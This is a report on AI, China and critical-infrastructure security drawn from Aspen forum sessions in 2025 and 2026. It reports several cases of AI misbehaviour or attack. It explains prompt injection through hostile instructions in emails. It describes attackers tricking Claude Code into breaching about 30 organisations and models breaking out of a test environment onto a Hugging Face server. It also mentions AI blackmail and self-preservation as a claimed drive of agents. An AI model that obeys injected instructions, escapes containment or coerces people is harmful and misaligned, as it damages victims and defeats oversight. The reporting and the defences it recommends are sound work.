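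Anja Manuel, the Forum's host and also a panelist, spoke mainly about China. She expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, and said China was ahead in teaching people to use AI, with lessons for every schoolchild starting in September. Kent Walker of Google called the race "neck and neck", with the US months ahead overall but perhaps behind in some areas. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, so Walker's estimate has proved more accurate than Manuel's.

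Walker also cited the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that the US led in 60 of 64 critical technologies in 2003 and that China now leads in 57. Those rankings count highly cited research, so they are better evidence of the strength of China's universities than of its products. He recommended Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* for its argument that a country gains more from spreading a technology through its own economy than from inventing it. Chhabra had made a similar case for adoption the day before.

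Manuel and Petraeus disagreed about the Pentagon. She compared it to the *Titanic* and said everyone could see the iceberg. Although the Trump administration's defense officials had boycotted her conference four days earlier, she gave the administration "an enormous amount of credit" for trying to turn the ship. Petraeus repeated the word "trying". He thought that the armed forces, manufacturers and Congress all had reasons to protect old equipment and contracts, and that China would learn more from Ukraine than the United States would.

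Manuel and Walker differed more quietly over safety. The moderator, Mary Louise Kelly of NPR, read Walker a question that Google's AI assistant had written for him about how the company balanced profit against catastrophic misuse. He described built-in limits on what models will do, teams that try to break them, and joint research with other companies. When pressed for an example of Google holding back, he recalled research on recognizing speech at a distance. The company had published only the part that helped people with hearing loss, because the rest could have aided surveillance. The example shows some restraint, but it was several years old and predated the current commercial race.

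Manuel also wanted outside checks. She feared a "9/11 of AI", in which someone uses a model to help make a weapon of mass destruction, and a "Chernobyl of AI", in which the technology itself causes the harm, for instance by copying itself in ways nobody intended. She proposed testing models before release and praised Britain's AI Safety Institute, to which Google and others submitted models voluntarily. She said Chinese scientists shared her worries. In the *Intelligent Defense* collection the previous autumn, she had argued for compulsory tests of the largest models, but she did not press that demand on stage. Walker agreed that research on keeping AI under control was extremely important, then returned to the past benefits of technology.

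### AI agents as insiders

The US Cybersecurity Group discussed AI agents at its own summer meeting. In an article Aspen Digital published afterwards, a participant who had opened one of the sessions argued that organizations should treat agents as employees and therefore as possible insider threats. Like employees, agents have legitimate access to files and systems, can make mistakes, and can be tricked by outsiders. But they don't tire, and their owner or an attacker can run as many copies as computers and electricity allow.

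The article's most important technical point is that current AI systems do not separate instructions from data. Ordinary software can keep its commands apart from the documents it processes, but a language model reads both as text, so it may follow a hostile instruction in an email as if its owner had given it. Built-in safeguards reduce this risk but do not remove it. The article therefore recommended limits outside the model: a narrow role, access only to what the task requires, and continuous checks on what the agent does. This is sound advice, because such limits still help when the model follows a hostile instruction.

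The article is less careful about motives. It notes that scientists do not understand what a "self" could mean for an AI system, but later lists self-preservation among the things that drive agents. Cases of AI attempting blackmail justify precautions, but they do not establish why the AI did so. The article also expresses regret that there is no unit for how well an AI system's behavior matches its owner's intentions, as the bit is for information, and warns that the administration's AI Action Plan is highly deregulatory.

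A second participant described the same meeting in Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Before Times* (2025). According to this account, those present broadly agreed that AI still favored defenders but that the advantage might not last. The company's researchers had used AI to simulate an attack, from break-in to data theft, in 25 minutes. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when customers worry about them. Both accounts also recommended dividing AI security into five layers: data, model, infrastructure, application and governance. Kemba Walden, one of the group's chairs, had developed this method with a colleague at Paladin.

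### Washington in November and December

In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had posed as security testers and tricked its Claude Code tool into attacking roughly 30 companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. The Aspen Cyber Summit met in Washington the following week, on November 18. Aspen Digital's *Top U.S. Cyber Leaders to Headline 10th Annual Aspen Cyber Summit* (2025) listed AI security among the planned topics and gave an expected attendance of about 500.

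Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, told the Summit that adversaries now had a capability with a speed and scale "we haven't seen before". Breaking Defense's *Chinese use of Claude AI for hacking will drive demand for AI* (2025) reported that he also predicted "tremendous advances" in using AI for defense over the next six months. Experts the magazine interviewed separately were more guarded. They thought agents could multiply attacks on poorly protected networks but could not yet break into the hardest targets, and nobody seemed to have a comparable system working for defense. The summer meeting's view that defenders were ahead already looked doubtful.

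Serving officials attended the Summit, so the July boycott did not extend to the whole administration or to every Aspen event. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, previewed a short national strategy meant to impose "costs and consequences" on foreign hackers, according to Nextgov's *National cyber strategy coming ‘as quickly as possible,’ official says* (2025). In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary, *Cairncross talks cyber strategy, shaping adversarial behavior*, AI came up as something that made existing threats worse.

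The Forum's own relations with the White House had not broken down either. Andy Baker, the deputy national security adviser, discussed the administration's new National Security Strategy with Manuel at the Forum's DC Edition in December, which had more than 250 attendees, according to Aspen Security Forum's *The Weekly Leaf* (2025). The session was off the record, so the public cannot know whether he mentioned AI.

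Manuel discussed it publicly on December 10, in the session transcribed as Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2025). Just back from China, she described mountains covered in solar panels to power data centers for Huawei and Tencent. She again judged Chinese models about level with American ones, but said the US still had a real lead in the most advanced chips. She therefore thought it was a mistake to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best.

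Manuel rejected the argument that selling chips to China would keep its companies dependent on American technology. She said they were racing to end that dependence and would use the chips to compete in the meantime. She thought the Biden administration's controls had gone a little too far, and wanted the US and its allies to withhold only the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. She also conceded that a country can do only so much to slow a rival and must mostly advance faster itself, so she criticized deep cuts to the National Science Foundation. If China is catching up as fast as she believes, chip controls can delay it but won't preserve the American lead indefinitely.

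On the same panel, Michael Pillsbury of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, returned to the danger that Belcher had raised in July. He said the Chinese and American militaries both already used AI in weapon systems, and nuclear commanders might be tempted to use it to tell a real attack from a false alarm. He recalled a Russian who had overridden sensors that wrongly indicated incoming American missiles. Pillsbury wanted humans, not AI, to make such judgments, and thought the subject belonged in talks with China on avoiding nuclear war. Steve Biegun, a former deputy secretary of state on the panel, thought Washington wanted official talks, but China had so far rebuffed them. Meanwhile, former officials were discussing nuclear stability in unofficial meetings.

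## 2026: capable cyber models, China and the defense of infrastructure

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations early access so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Speakers at Aspen had argued since 2023 about whether AI would favor attackers or defenders, and the answer now depended partly on who got the strongest models and when.

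On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit certain advanced models for a voluntary federal review 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Agencies had until August 1 to design the procedure. The order also provided for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and wider access for state and local authorities to defensive AI tools, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains. It expressly disclaimed any power to require licenses.

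Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a model of the same class that the company had released to the public three days earlier. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, the two sides disagreed about a possible way around the models' safeguards that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic shut out all its customers, which it found simpler than sorting them by nationality. MeriTalk reported that the government let some users have Mythos 5 back on June 27 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

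RUSI objected less to government access than to its terms. The June 2 order uses a classified threshold to determine which models it covers. The European Union's AI Act also lets officials demand information and evaluate models, but the law setting out their powers is public. The US government has a reason for some secrecy, since adversaries could learn from a public threshold which abilities it fears most. That would justify hiding the details of a test, but not who may be tested or how a company can appeal.

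### Who should get a model first

Four employees of the cable company Comcast argued, in a paper that Aspen Digital published as their own view, that developers should not decide alone who gets early use of a model with advanced hacking abilities. Their guide was coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time to fix it. Before this practice took hold, researchers sometimes published flaws without warning, makers sometimes denied them, and users suffered as a result.

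The Comcast employees saw three risks in letting developers decide who gets access. No developer knows all the equipment that power, telephone and financial networks use, so its list of partners will leave gaps. Companies left off the list cannot tell whether they were excluded because of risk or personal connections, and they may lose customers to rivals who are on it. A developer may also release new abilities faster than defenders can cope with them. The employees proposed a public set of rules covering who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and who writes and enforces the terms. They thought existing advisory bodies could run it without licenses or heavy regulation.

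The comparison with disclosure fits the procedure better than it fits what would be shared. A report of a flaw concerns one product and would naturally go to its maker, whereas a model can find flaws in anyone's product. Each new participant therefore receives a possible weapon, which someone might steal from them. Comcast, as a large communications company, would also have a good chance of qualifying. Still, published criteria would be better than either a classified threshold or the private discretion of companies, which Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI had described in 2025.

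The Global Cybersecurity Group, Aspen Digital's body for allied countries, met in Tokyo from May 25 to 27 with advanced AI models on its agenda. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office was its partner for the closed meeting. Aspen Digital (2026) listed Amazon's cloud business, Google, Mastercard and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, among the organizations with members at the meeting. Aspen Digital expected the meeting to inform later recommendations.

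After another of the group's meetings, in New York, individual participants made proposals under their own names. Lisa Fong suggested seven features for governing AI and cybersecurity that build on measures governments already have, according to Aspen Digital's *Cybersecurity* page. Narun Popattanachai proposed that every major digital law undergo a cybersecurity impact assessment, based on five questions, to test whether the law would work.

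The June dispute supports Popattanachai's proposal. When Anthropic shut out all its customers, they included any who were using Mythos 5 to repair their own systems, a problem that an assessment might have revealed. But officials who believe they face an emergency will rarely wait for an assessment, so the proposal suits ordinary legislation better than export orders.

### The July Forum

More than 600 people attended the Aspen Security Forum in person from July 14 to 17, two weeks after Fable 5 came back. Four sessions in the forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026) deal most directly with AI, China and digital security.

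| Date | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| July 15 | The China Challenge | Nicholas Burns, Tarun Chhabra (Anthropic), Elizabeth Economy (Hoover Institution), Robert Thomson (News Corp) |
| July 15 | The New Security Imperative: Digital Resilience Through Integration | Burns, Lisa Monaco (Microsoft), Wolfgang Schmidt (former German minister), Kaupo Rosin (Estonian foreign intelligence) |
| July 16 | What's Next: How AI Is Impacting Safety and National Security | David van Weel (Dutch justice minister), Anne Neuberger (Andreessen Horowitz), Robin Colwell (Intel), Amber Miller (Hewlett Foundation) |
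| July 16 | Agents of Change: AI Diffusion, Digital Sovereignty, and Security | Timothy Haugh (former director of the National Security Agency), Talal Al Kaissi (G42) |

Anthropic was the only leading American developer of frontier models with a speaker, though OpenAI and Google had both had speakers a year earlier. Several other speakers had changed roles. Neuberger, who had come to the 2024 Forum as a White House official, now worked for a venture capital firm. Monaco, one of the US Cybersecurity Group's first chairs, had become Microsoft's president of global affairs. On the July 16 panel about AI and national security, van Weel was the only speaker in public office. Colwell worked for Intel, in which the US government held shares, and Miller's foundation had paid for the launch of the Cybersecurity Group.

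For a second year, the agenda included no serving official from the Pentagon's own staff, so the Forum discussed military technology without the people currently responsible for buying it. The closest was Robert Lighthizer, who chairs an advisory board there and spoke about trade. Vice Admiral Trey Whitworth, whom the department had withdrawn in 2025, returned after retiring and interviewed the journalist Katrina Manson about her book on Project Maven, the military program that brought AI into the analysis of drone video.

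Anja Manuel, the host, warned in a Bloomberg interview that the world was entering an era of "extreme cyberwarfare enabled by AI", according to the headline in the Aspen Security Forum's newsletter. In one of that summer's best-known incidents, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what the company thought was a closed environment when they broke out onto the internet and into a server of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No foreign power had directed the models, so the incident was closer to the "Chernobyl of AI" that Manuel had feared in 2025 than to warfare, though on a far smaller scale than she had feared.

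The Forum's next meeting, the DC Edition, is due on December 9, 2026.

### How far behind China is

*The Chosun Daily*, a South Korean newspaper, quoted Chhabra and three other Forum speakers in a story about American worries over China's progress in technology and shipbuilding. Chhabra discussed the AI race more fully that summer on a podcast with another guest, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy. The Freeman Spogli Institute's transcript is titled *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

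Chhabra estimated that the best American models were six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and Baker guessed about six months. In December 2025, Manuel had judged the two countries' models to be about level.

Chhabra thought the lead could be closer to 18 months without distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers to large numbers of questions. He did not explain how he reached that figure, and his company would gain from a crackdown. Baker was more cautious, pointing out that OpenAI distills its own models and that Chinese researchers were talented enough to build very capable ones even without distillation. She worried most that people who copy a model's abilities often leave out its safeguards.

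Chhabra argued that restricting chips still matters even if distillation gives away so much, because "you can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." A Chinese developer needs chips to train a model and more chips to serve its users. China has plenty of new electricity, as he had said in 2025, but the heads of its AI labs complain about a shortage of computing. Their complaints are better evidence than the word of an American competitor. They show that the controls hurt now, but not how long the effect will last.

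If Chhabra is right, defenders have six to nine months to fix the flaws that the best American model can find before a Chinese model can find them too. Many Chinese models are free to download, so criminals could have them at the same time as governments. Chhabra said that a constant gap becomes less reassuring as models improve, because a model some months behind the best may still be dangerous.

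He also said that, in the government's view, the least restricted frontier models should go only to users whom the developer knows and trusts, and models open to everyone need strong safeguards. Officials had begun testing such safeguards, three years after Arati Prabhakar told the Forum that nobody had the tools for this kind of testing. Baker said OpenAI was still discussing with the government how to measure a model's abilities and how to decide when its safeguards were sufficient.

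Al Kaissi came to the Forum as a buyer of chips. G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and he also runs Core42, its cloud computing business. *The National*, an Emirati newspaper, reported Core42's view that an American decision to raise the United Arab Emirates' export status would strengthen AI security. Core42 has an obvious interest in that conclusion because it needs American chips. Whether the conclusion is correct depends on who can use the chips once they arrive. Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who hosted the podcast, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were renting computing power from data centers in countries such as Malaysia, which would let them use chips that never enter China.

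### Defense at machine speed

At the Aspen Cyber Summit in Washington on November 18, speakers discussed AI mainly as a problem for the people who run networks, power lines and water systems. The fullest account is *The 2026 Aspen Cyber Summit at Plaintext Speed* by the blogger hrbrmstr (2026), who had all fifteen recorded sessions transcribed. The quotations below rely on that account, though its transcript wrongly dates the opening session to November 17, when the organizers held only a reception.

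Neuberger said that "at machine speed, the only defense is a machine speed defense." Drew Bagley of CrowdStrike supported the point with the fastest case his company had seen the year before, in which an intruder moved from the first computer to another in 27 seconds. That was an extreme case, as hrbrmstr pointed out, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. But even a much slower intruder could act faster than a person who must read an alert, decide what it means and disconnect a machine. AI agents also let one attacker attempt many break-ins at once.

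Her conclusion carries a risk, because defensive software that responds in seconds needs permission to shut down machines or cut connections without human approval. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which Neuberger had helped to manage, showed how much damage trusted security software can do by mistake. Automatic defense makes sense where a mistake means a blocked laptop, but it needs much tighter limits where a mistake could stop a pump or a power station. The US Cybersecurity Group had drawn a similar distinction in its 2024 report.

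Haugh, who shared the session with Neuberger, called AI "an opportunity to make a vulnerable world far safer." The organizers had asked them how investment in AI and quantum computing could strengthen the country. Neuberger's firm makes such investments, so she was not neutral on whether the country needed more of them.

### Protecting the data centers

Adam Chan of the Federal Communications Commission, James Higgins of CoreWeave and Puesh Kumar of the utility American Electric Power spoke on another panel about the security of AI systems themselves. Aspen Digital's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists weak points at every level: the power supply, buildings that several companies share, the supply of chips, and training data that an attacker has tampered with. According to hrbrmstr's summary, the panel argued that electricity comes first because data centers, cloud services and AI all stop without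 it. An attack on a substation can interrupt a developer's service even if its model is perfectly guarded.

The organizers also asked the panel whether the government should designate AI as critical infrastructure. In the United States, that status usually gives an industry a federal agency to work with and a channel for sharing warnings. Its value depends on whether the agency has enough staff. Speakers in six of the fifteen sessions brought up the funding and staffing of CISA, so a new designation might increase the agency's duties but not its capacity.

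In a session on other countries' experience, speakers also discussed physical threats. Drones and missiles had hit data centers in the Persian Gulf, and broken undersea cables had cut connections in Vietnam and Tonga. The speakers counted only 16 cable repair ships in their part of the world, many of them Chinese-owned. The attacks in the Gulf complicate the case for spreading American chips to allies there, because the export rules that govern who buys the chips cannot protect the data centers that house them.

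### Who installs the patch?

Jason Kwon of OpenAI told the Summit that frontier models could find a flaw and draft a patch in 18 minutes. Hrbrmstr doubted that such patches would always be good, and objected that fast drafting does not help a water utility that has one part-time IT specialist and can never take its equipment offline.

The objection is strong because writing a patch is only the first step. Someone at the utility then has to learn that the patch exists, work out which machines need it, check that it won't disrupt the water supply, and shut equipment down to install it. AI has sped up the writing of patches far more than the other steps. Releasing patches faster can even hurt those who are slow to install them, because attackers study a published patch to find the flaws in the old code and then look for machines that still run it.

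The problem is worst in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Speakers at the session on this subject said that operators in some places install only 10 to 20 percent of patches, and that some devices are still connected directly to the open internet. Many of these systems are old and hard to take offline. In rural areas, security is often a part-time job.

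OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already announced a $1 billion program on September 3 for water systems, electricity providers, local governments and other essential services, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The money covers subsidized access to OpenAI's models, training and technical help, according to the company's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The training and technical help address the central problem, but subsidized access is less useful to a utility that has nobody to act on what a model finds. Because the $1 billion also includes access to a product that OpenAI prices itself, the figure overstates how much new labor the program will provide.

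Speakers on local government doubted that money was usually the first obstacle and put more blame on governance, purchasing rules and lack of staff time. New York State addresses these problems directly by providing security as a shared service. It offers its 62 counties software that watches their computers for intruders, a search for systems they have left exposed, and a joint center that monitors for attacks. Data-sharing agreements let state staff step in during an incident. A county can therefore get skilled help without hiring a specialist it may not be able to find. This looks like the most convincing of the remedies, though monitoring is easier to centralize than repairs, such as fixing a pump controller in a particular town.

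Volunteers can fill some of the gap. Speakers described university clinics, a center that works with small water utilities, and a pool of about 19,000 experts. They warned that free help could not replace paid local staff. They also argued that funders, who already pay for security after an attack, should include it in their grants from the start.

A utility that cannot patch in time can still limit the damage. Speakers on the energy panel advised operators to assume that some break-ins will succeed, to separate the controls of physical equipment from office networks, and to keep the power on while they deal with the intruder. The operational technology panel wanted staff to practice rebuilding their systems, not just talk through a hypothetical attack. Small utilities also lack time for this preparation, but they can schedule it in advance, unlike an urgent patch.
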